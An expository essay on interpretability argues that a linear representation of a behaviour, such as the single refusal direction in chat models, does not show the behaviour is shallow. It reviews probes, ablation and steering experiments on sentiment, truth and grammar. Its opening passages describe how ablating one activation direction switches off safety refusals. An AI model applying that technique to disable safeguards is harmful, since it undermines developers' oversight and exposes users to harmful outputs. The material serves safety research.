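# Why a behaviour's linear representation does not show that the behaviour is shallow

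## What it means for a behaviour to be linear, and what it means for it to be shallow

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns most of what it knows in pretraining, on very large collections of text. Its developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes safety training. The most familiar result of safety training is refusal, in which the model declines requests for things like a bomb tutorial or a phishing email. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that removing one direction from a model's internal activations switches off refusal in open chat models of 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

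Because one direction controls refusal, many readers conclude that safety training is shallow. They reason that something occupying one direction, in a space of thousands of dimensions, must be simple, easy to reach and separate from the rest of what the model does, so safety training must have made a small addition and left the rest of the model as it was. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which argues for starting alignment in pretraining, makes a similar argument. It calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow" and lists the single direction among the mechanisms that make it so, alongside the few output tokens and the few neurons on which safety seems to depend.

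Arditi and colleagues also think that safety training is brittle, but their reason is that an easy edit undoes it, as easy fine-tuning on harmful examples already did. Their argument depends only on the ease of removal, so it would hold equally well if the edit had involved forty directions, provided that it was still easy to make. Whether the linear encoding tells us anything about depth is a separate question, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, leaves open. It treats the ablation results as causal evidence for a modular mechanism in the model families tested, and the depth of safety's integration as an open measurement question.

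### Activations, directions and ablation

At each layer the model holds an activation for each token, which is a vector of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds the result of its computation to it. The running total passed from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream. A direction is a unit vector r in the same space. The projection r·x is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with the entries of r as weights, and it measures how strongly the activation x expresses that direction. A concept has a linear representation when a weighted sum of this kind, using one direction or a few, recovers it.

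The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. The experimenter runs the model on two classes of input, say positive and negative film reviews, averages the activations within each class, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

r = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

For refusal, the two classes are harmful and harmless instructions. The method is crude because it finds whatever separates the two sets. If the positive reviews happen to be longer, the direction will partly represent length as well as sentiment. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this contamination from factors that co-occur in the data. Arditi and colleagues call their vector the refusal direction for convenience, but acknowledge that it may represent harm, danger, or something people have no name for.

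With a direction in hand, an experimenter can do two things. Steering adds a multiple of it, x′ = x + αr, to induce or strengthen a behaviour. Directional ablation subtracts the activation's component along it:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

In an invented model whose activations have three entries, the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents sentiment. Its length is one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A glowing review produces the activation x = (5, 0, 2). The projection of x on r is 0.6·5 + 0.8·0 + 0·2 = 3, which indicates strongly positive sentiment. Ablation subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0) from x and leaves x′ = (3.2, −2.4, 2), whose projection on r is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0.

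Suppose a hostile review produces the activation (2, −4, 2), whose projection onto r is −2. Ablation turns this into (3.2, −2.4, 2) as well. The two reviews' activations differed only along r, so the later layers now receive the same vector for both, and nothing they compute from it can separate praise from abuse. Steering could instead turn the hostile review's activation into the other review's, since adding 5r to it gives (5, 0, 2).

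This arithmetic does not depend on how the model arrived at the 3. The model could have computed it from a list of happy words or through a long chain of processing that handles irony, negation and faint praise, and the ablation would look the same in both cases.

In real models, experimenters usually repeat the subtraction at every layer and token position so that no later component can write the direction back in. They can also build it into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − rrᵀW. The refusal edit is often called a rank-one edit because the subtracted matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Ablation can also cause collateral damage, which means it removes more than the experimenter intended. This can happen because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.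 *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest case, in which three independent concepts cannot all stay at right angles in two dimensions and an intervention on one moves the others.

### Linear, one-dimensional, low-rank, early

Discussions of refusal often run together four properties that have little to do with one another.

Linear readability is the weakest sense in which a behaviour can be linear. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, define it for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs. Some weighted sum of the activation, plus a constant, must predict the feature with an expected error below a stated tolerance. They separate this from the claim that the model uses the representation, which only an intervention can support. Even readability can depend on how the feature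 is described. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. In the models that Arditi and colleagues edited, refusal meets the tests for both readability and use. Neither test measures how much processing is needed to compute the feature's value along its direction, or how much later processing depends on that value.

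A feature can also be linear without being one-dimensional. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), concedes that his team's earlier definition of a linear representation confused the two. For him, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector, and both can hold for a feature that fills several dimensions. The research behind *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) prompted this correction by finding that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues count the circle as a counterexample to the claim that all features are linear directions, while Olah's definition allows it, so they disagree about what "linear" means. The number of dimensions matters less to the question of shallowness than it seems to, because it is only a count of the numbers that carry the concept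 at one point in the computation. A concept carried by one number can still take a lot of computation to produce.

Another sense of "shallow" concerns the size of the change in the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, so training adjusts few numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has more than seven billion parameters, while adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes in all). Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. That gain is probably overstated, because the untrained model scores 88.2% on the same benchmark in another of the paper's tables. But the average over six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2,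 so adjusting 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that improvement.

A 26-byte update does not show that multi-step arithmetic is shallow, because the update must draw on processing that pretraining had already put in place. This fits a remark by Arditi and colleagues that fine-tuning seems to nudge existing circuitry more than it builds new circuits. The size of the update a behaviour needs also depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the same 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K.

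"Early" and "late" can refer to layers or to positions in the response, and calling a behaviour "surface-level" makes the two easy to confuse. Refusal has no special place among the layers. Lee and colleagues cite work by Agarwal, Navani and Barez on a 28-layer model, in which probing and steering worked best at the 15th layer for refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, persuasion, pessimism and hallucination alike. One established sense of "shallow" refers instead to position in the response.

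### Four things people mean by "shallow"

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. To measure this, they took harmful answers and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the aligned model's predictions and the base model's at each token. In the Llama and Gemma models of the time, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. They call alignment deep if the model can recover after a harmful opening. These definitions don't involve directions in activation space, so a behaviour could affect only the first few words and have a non-linear encoding, or affect a whole response and be encoded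 along a single direction.

The meaning of "shallow" has since widened. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with the definition and describes later work as extending it to safety mechanisms concentrated in a few parts of the network: 50 attention heads in one study, 5% of the neurons in another, and one neuron in a third. These findings concern location in the network rather than in the response. Not everyone regards concentration as a fault. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the intervention at a small number of positions, but replaces the fragile refusal phrase with an explicit assessment and a decision that governs what follows.

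In a more everyday sense, a behaviour is shallow if it is easy to remove. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) opens by saying that post-training alignment is shallow in a measurable way, because an edit to one direction stops the refusals. The paper then limits this claim, since the edit shows how easily refusal can be removed but does not show which information the refusal decision was using.

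That leads to the complaint that refusal is a reflex with no understanding behind it. Here the evidence is mixed, and it doesn't follow the other senses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a response, and finds that the activations there separate harmful from harmless content more and more cleanly as the response goes on. So a model can be well into a harmful answer and still carry a readable signal that the answer is harmful. In that case its refusal is shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, while its recognition of harm persists. (A readable signal need not be one the model uses, as Lee and colleagues would insist.)

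Reblitz-Richardson tested whether models use their moral comprehension when they refuse. In OLMo-3, a model with published training checkpoints, moral comprehension formed during pretraining and survived post-training. Refusal drew on a narrow cue of harm, and about three quarters of its causal input lay outside the subspace that carries moral content. Ablating the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but left moral judgement almost unchanged, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75. This evidence suggests that refusal draws on some understanding, but much less than the model has. However, the causal result comes from a single model, and in his cross-model comparison Llama's refusals drew on broad moral content.

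People also call a behaviour shallow when it seems unconnected to the rest of the model, and their evidence is often geometric. In OLMo-3, for example, only a tenth of the refusal direction's length lies within the moral subspace. But Reblitz-Richardson himself warns against drawing strong conclusions from such near-right angles. The refusal decision sits at one control token, where the activations have only about 15 effective dimensions, while moral content is readable at other tokens, so the architecture already makes separation likely. Any influence of the content on the decision would have to travel through the attention heads that carry information between tokens, and it could do so even if the two directions were at right angles.

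### Fragile and shallow

A behaviour is fragile if it disappears under a small change of a stated kind, such as an edit to the weights, some further training or a different prompt. Fragility is relative to the kind of change, so a model that loses its refusals after a rank-one edit may keep them under every prompt that users try.

A behaviour is shallow if a small change removes it lastingly, does little harm to anything else, and leaves nothing in the model that restores it. This definition requires much more than linearity, and it applies most naturally to a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

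There is no natural cut-off for calling a change "small", so a claim that a change is small needs a comparison, ideally with what the same change does to other behaviours. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, which examines the related hypothesis that post-training merely surfaces what a model learned in pretraining. Earlier researchers had argued for this hypothesis on the grounds that adaptation takes few examples, changes few parameters, and sometimes needs no change to the weights at all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put these arguments on one scale by measuring the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a target score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They still declined to name a length below which an adaptation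 counts as superficial, because they could see no principled way to pick one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) calls the hypothesis closely related to shallow safety alignment but leaves the deeper connection to future work.

The definition of "shallow" calls for three kinds of evidence and does not mention a direction. The first is redundancy, or whether the model has more than one route to the behaviour, since a behaviour with several routes may survive the loss of any one of them. The second is the collateral damage from removing the behaviour, which has to be checked well beyond a handful of standard benchmarks. The third is recoverability, or how easily the behaviour comes back compared with how hard it is to train from scratch. If fifty examples were enough to restore refusal in an ablated model, and a model that had never refused needed fifty thousand,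 then the ablation would have left most of what produces refusal in place.

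## Why language models store most concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. It grew out of work on word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems learned for single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so one difference could serve as a gender direction for many words. The phrase caught on much later, and Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

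People have reported directions for many kinds of concepts. Lee and colleagues list plurals, the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political leaning, truthfulness, sycophancy and the Golden Gate Bridge. A model can often tell that a word is plural from its ending, but it can't work out a book's release date that way. The variety of these concepts suggests that linear representation isn't limited to simple ones.

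The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are directions, and a handful of counterexamples refute it. The weak form is that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues consider this almost impossible to falsify, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". The claim that matters for shallowness is between these two, that most of the concepts people have looked for, simple or not, have turned out to be linear. This claim generalises from published results, and many of the people who published them were looking for directions.

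### Why training produces directions

The architecture partly explains why models store most concepts as directions. Each layer begins by multiplying the activation by weight matrices, and each row of a matrix computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A neuron can therefore detect a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction, whereas a more complicated encoding would need further computation. Layers also write their output by matrix multiplication, so a neuron that detects a concept adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. On this account, training favours encodings that later layers can read with little computation, though Lee and colleagues regard that as largely speculative.

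*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if every feature must be both stored as a direction and readable by a weighted sum. This is a reason to doubt that a shortage of room would force models to store concepts in some other format.

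The output layer gives a firmer argument. A language model turns its final activation λ(x) for a context x into predictions by taking the dot product with a vector γ(y) for each possible next token y, so that P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing one such probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build on this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They prove that if the differences for king and queen, man and woman, and so on all point the same way, that common direction can also be used to read the concept from the activation. Adding a related vector to the activation changes the concept without changing independent concepts. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including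 verb endings, capital cities and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces the alignment of these differences to next-token training. Some contexts rule a concept out. For example, after a sentence about a male monarch, "queen" has a probability near zero. The formula above can only approach zero if the dot product becomes very large, so training keeps pushing the vectors for "queen" and "king" apart. This is in effect a classification problem, and for such problems gradient descent is known to settle on the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Every pair of words that differs only in gender poses the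 same problem and so ends up with the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues checked this on simulated data with three to seven yes-or-no concepts. The average cosine similarity between the differences for a given concept was between 0.97 and 1, where 1 means exactly parallel. A random process had generated the concepts' connections and probabilities, so the concepts had no content. The training objective and the optimiser were enough to make them linear. In LLaMA-2, the predicted alignment was only partial, which they attributed to the complexity of language and to abstract concepts that may fill more than one dimension.

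More recent theory follows the process through training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a small network that sees objects with a shape and a colour. They compare the direction that separates red squares from red circles with the one that separates blue squares from blue circles. The cosine similarity α between the two is 1 when shape has a single direction regardless of colour. In the simplest version of the network, with only linear layers, training ends at

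α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y measure how far shape and colour are entangled in the inputs and in the training targets. Suppose the two shape directions are at right angles in the raw inputs (ν_x = 1) and the targets are nearly clean (ν_y = 0.01). The square root is then 0.1, and α comes out at 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. A concept with no common direction in the input has acquired one in the hidden layer. Yang and colleagues also find that α rises with the number of layers, so a tidy direction can be the product of more processing.

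The training data also affect which concepts become linear. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives, although models learn both relations well. The linear relations were those whose terms often occur together in the training text. Truth may have become linear in a similar way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues in which a truth direction emerged simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pretraining, well before safety training.

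The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### What a direction adds to the odds

Suppose a reader is undecided about whether some disposition is shallow, and gives it a probability of 0.5. An experiment then shows that the disposition is linear. How far this should move the reader depends on how often shallow dispositions are linear and how often deep ones are. Nobody has measured either frequency, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Say that 95% of shallow dispositions are linear and 90% of deep ones. Bayes' rule gives

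P(shallow | linear) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 0.51

The experiment has moved the reader from 50% to about 51%. The change would be small from any starting point, because the finding multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

Linearity would be stronger evidence that a behaviour is shallow if deep dispositions were seldom linear. If only half of them were linear, finding a linear representation would raise the probability that the behaviour is shallow to 66%. For that probability to reach 90%, only about one deep disposition in ten could be linear. There is no agreed list of deep dispositions to check, so 0.90 may be too high an estimate of the share that are linear. But the explanations above make a figure like 0.10 hard to believe. They rely on matrix multiplication, the output formula, gradient descent and word statistics, none of which depends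 on how hard a disposition would be to remove or what else would break with it.

### Finding a direction too easily

The calculation assumes that the experiment established a linear representation. Finding a direction is not enough to establish one, because the usual search methods always return a direction. Difference-in-means, for example, returns a vector for any two sets of prompts, including two random halves of the same set. Scaling the vector to length one then hides how small the difference was.

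Researchers use the word "direction" for both a probe's weights and a steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If someone multiplied one entry of every activation by ten, the matching entry of the steering vector would have to be multiplied by ten to have the same effect, while the matching probe weight would have to be divided by ten. A probe's success therefore does not guarantee that its weights will work as a steering vector.

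A probe that sorts its training examples perfectly may also have found nothing. Take 256 prompts and a model whose activations have 4,096 entries. Write the activations as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a list y of +1s and −1s. A direction w reproduces every label if

Xw = y

which is a system of 256 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Provided the points are in general position, meaning here that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the system always has a solution, for instance w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Nothing in this depends on what the labels mean. The experimenter could have assigned them by tossing a coin, and each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible labellings would still have a direction that separates it perfectly. The guarantee lapses once there are enough examples. In a plane, a straight line can separate any labelling of three points that don't themselves lie on a line, but no line separates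 the four corners of a square when opposite corners share a label.

Difference-in-means does not fit the labels in this way, but it can also classify its training data correctly using a direction that represents nothing. Suppose the 256 activations are pure noise, each with 4,096 independent entries of variance one, and we split them at random into two equal classes. Each activation is part of its own class average. Ignoring a common scale factor, its overlap with itself adds about 4,096 to its projection, on the correct side of zero. Its chance overlaps with the other 255 activations add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The training points therefore lie roughly four standard deviations on the correct side, so nearly all of them are classified correctly. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, which weakens the effect.

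Other geometric findings can also arise too easily to be strong evidence. Park and colleagues also reported that unrelated concepts lie nearly at right angles. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that such patterns appear almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular.

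### What has to carry the claim

Testing on new examples easily identifies a direction fitted to random labels, because its accuracy falls to 50%. It is less good at identifying a direction that tracks something merely correlated with the concept, such as length, because new prompts from the same dataset will have the same correlation.

A harder test is to use a probe in a context it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues consider a shape probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. They derive its approximate error as Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, k measures how well separated the blue shapes are, and α measures how closely the shape directions for red and blue objects align, from 0 at right angles to 1 when parallel. With k = 2, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5 and 50% when α is 0. The probe would be equally accurate on red objects in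 all three cases.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found another way for a probe to pass a held-out test. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 17. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. This also works on held-out text because the same words recur in new sentences.

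| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the meaningless tags. The probe with a hidden layer scored only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorising the meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. The linear probe was more selective, but it still got 71% of the meaningless tags right.

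Control tasks have a weakness of their own, because success on random labels can depend on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that it comes from the probe alone, after a probe that looked highly selective by other tests scored 74% on random tags. Hewitt and Liang had already noticed that probes on ELMo's first layer were less selective than those on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

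Newer work uses controls that test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would yield the answer when patched in. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels among activations at the same position, which preserved only the link between position and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. A similar control for a harm direction could shuffle labels among prompts of equal length.

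Only an intervention can show that the model also uses the direction. Park and colleagues added their gender vector to the activation for "Long live the", and "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. In a related test, the same vector barely changed the choice between "king" and "King".

### Concepts that do not fit on a line

The best-known exception is the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. By softened versions of that test, the weekdays in GPT-2 form an irreducible two-dimensional feature. If Monday is at angle zero and each day is a seventh of a turn after the last, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate on the axis through Monday, cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62, so that axis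 can't tell them apart. In the plane, "two days later" is a rotation by two steps. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circle for this kind of arithmetic.

The experiments that found the circle of weekdays suggested that it represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions this. It took web text ending in a weekday, swapped in each of the other six days, and compared the activations. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together and did not systematically rotate them into the gaps between days. Other reported shapes include spirals for numbers and, in an older kind of network, concentric shells for a token's position.

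The known exceptions to linear encoding don't support the idea that non-linear concepts are deeper. The day of the week and a token's position are both encoded non-linearly, but both are superficial: the word "Tuesday" states the day outright, and a position is only a count. A book's release date takes more knowledge than either, and it is encoded linearly. If 5% of shallow dispositions and 10% of deep ones are non-linear, as in the earlier illustration, finding that a disposition is non-linear lowers the probability that it is shallow from 50% to 33%. But that shift comes entirely from a guess about those two small percentages.

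A non-linear encoding could still make a concept harder to edit. If a model encodes a concept as a circle, ablating one direction removes only one of the two dimensions of the circle's plane, and an experimenter who looks only for single directions may never find the other. Once someone has found the plane, removing it takes one more subtraction.

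## What happens when sentiment, truth and grammar are removed

Language models learn about sentiment, truth and grammar from ordinary text during pretraining, and researchers have found linear representations of all three. If a linear representation made a concept shallow, each of these should be easy to remove with little damage to the model. Experimenters have intervened on all three, mostly between 2020 and 2023 and on models that are small by current standards. Some removals did no measurable damage, while others eliminated at least a third of the model's correct word predictions.

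### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled a short film-review template with either two positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or two negative ones ("horrible", "hated"), and recorded the models' activations at the adjective.

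They then looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. Difference-in-means and the weights of a logistic regression probe use the labels. K-means clustering splits the activations into two groups without using the labels, and principal component analysis takes the direction along which the activations vary most. The fifth method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping its value between two prompts changes the model's output as much as possible. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, every pair of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. None had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

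To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of real film-review phrases, one positive and one negative. At a single layer, they replaced one phrase's projection onto the sentiment direction with the other's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, doing this with the direction from distributed alignment search flipped the model's classification in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The directions from the other four methods flipped only 12 to 17%, so similar directions can have quite different effects. Some of this gap is expected, because distributed alignment search is the only one of the five methods that optimises for changes in output. Tigges and colleagues also warn that it can overfit or push activations outside their normal range. Using two or three dimensions instead of one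 reduced the flips to 49% and 39% respectively.

For the ablation, they had the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia label reviews as positive or negative, and kept only reviews that contained a comma and that it labelled correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Ablating a few random directions instead changed the results by less than 1%.

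Much of the damage came from ablating the sentiment direction at the commas, which lowered accuracy by 18 points even when the experimenters ablated it nowhere else. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average one lowered it by 19 points, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along one direction. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had computed the overall sentiment of the preceding words and stored it there for later use.

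The direction also carries the results of subtle processing. In "You never fail", the projection of "fail" starts out negative in GPT-2's early layers and becomes positive once the model has taken "never" into account. Across 27 examples of negation, 78% to 100% of the projections changed sign between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method used to find the direction. One neuron that writes to the direction activates on "hesitate" after a negation, and another on the "but" that follows "not bad". Ablating the direction discards the output of these neurons but leaves the neurons in place.

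The ablation scores in the body of the paper are all for sentiment classification, so they don't show whether the ablated model also became worse at recalling facts or predicting ordinary text. Ablation probably did some damage there, since the next word often depends on whether the writer is pleased, but the amount has to be measured.

### Truth

The best-known experiments on truth shift activations along a direction instead of deleting it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used LLaMA-2 models and simple statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". They showed the model two labelled examples, then a new statement and the words "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE as the next word. To see whether the model would call a false statement true, they added the truth direction to the activations around the end of the statement,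 where earlier tests had suggested that the model represents whether the statement is true.

Their measure of success is the normalised indirect effect. Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. Write PD⁻ for its value on false statements, PD⁺ for its value on true ones, and PD⁻\* for its value on false statements after the intervention. Then

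NIE = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

In a hypothetical case, the model gives −0.5 for false statements and +0.5 for true ones, and the intervention raises the false ones to +0.27. The effect is the increase of 0.77 divided by the original gap of 1, or 0.77. A value of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The reverse experiment subtracts the direction from true statements and adapts the formula accordingly.

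The results below use directions found from statements about which country a city is in, and test them on statements about Spanish words.

| Model | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Difference-in-means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

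The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally accurately. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, pushing along the logistic regression direction changed the output much less. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to logistic regression tilting its weights to avoid interference from other features, which helps classification but gives a poor direction for changing the output.

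For example, suppose that an activation has two entries. Truth contributes +1 or −1 to the first, and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, adds a varying amount f to both. If f averages zero, true statements produce (1 + f, f) and average (1, 0), while false ones produce (−1 + f, f) and average (−1, 0). The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels f and leaves exactly +1 or −1. Adding (1, −1) to the average false statement moves it to (0, −1), which the probe scores as +1, the same as the average true statement. But if the model's later layers read truth from the first entry, this is only half the change needed, because that entry moves from −1 to 0 instead of +1. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), moves it all the way to +1.

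A large effect still doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from text that made no factual claims, using the difference between endings to which the model assigned high and low probability. In LLaMA-2-13B, this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, probably because the true statements about Spanish words are also the probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. As a classifier, the same direction did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, which suggests that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

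Negated statements are a good test of this. "Paris is not in France" is false, but it contains the familiar association between Paris and France. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was opposite to the one for negated statements, as expected if those layers mainly represented the association. The two directions were at right angles further on and had aligned by the later layers, so the shared direction appeared only after the model had done a fair amount of processing.

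More recent work finds that this alignment depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of that model. The bar for success was low, since a probe passed if it was more likely than not to score a random true statement above a random false one.

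The same study shows that pretraining makes truth easy for a probe to read. On statements about animals, probes separated true from false perfectly in the trained Llama-3.1-8B and did little better than chance when its weights were random. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on other formats. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, 55% of its sampled answers were correct. Among the answers that the probe classed as true (about four fifths of them), 64% were correct.

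Bao and colleagues found that a consistent truth direction was easier to find in more capable models. If a linear encoding were a sign of little processing, the direction should have been easiest to find in the weakest models. However, they tested only eight models from one family, which is a small sample.

They describe the causal role of their probes as unclear because they did not test whether the models use these directions. Marks and Tegmark did test this by shifting activations, but a shifted activation still carries a truth value, though the wrong one, that the model can go on using. Deleting the direction would leave the later layers without that signal. Neither study deleted the direction and then measured the model's general abilities, so neither shows how much else in a model depends on it.

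### Grammar

The experiments on grammar do delete information, and they measure the effect on a general task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) observed that a probe can find information the model never uses. So they removed a property from the activations and tested whether the model became worse at predicting words. They used BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words and whose activations have 768 entries.

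The procedure for removing a property trains a linear probe to predict it, subtracts the directions the probe used, and repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels (noun, verb, determiner and so on) and took 22 rounds to remove, or 264 directions, which is more than a third of the available dimensions.

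An edit of this size could do damage whatever it removed, so they also deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
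| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Syntactic dependencies | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Removing part of speech lowered this by 32 points, of which the random control accounts for between 4 and 5. Removing phrase boundaries raised it very slightly, although a linear probe could read them with 83 to 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. All the properties tested, including a finer division of parts of speech, were linearly readable in the same model, but removing them had quite different effects, and probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage.

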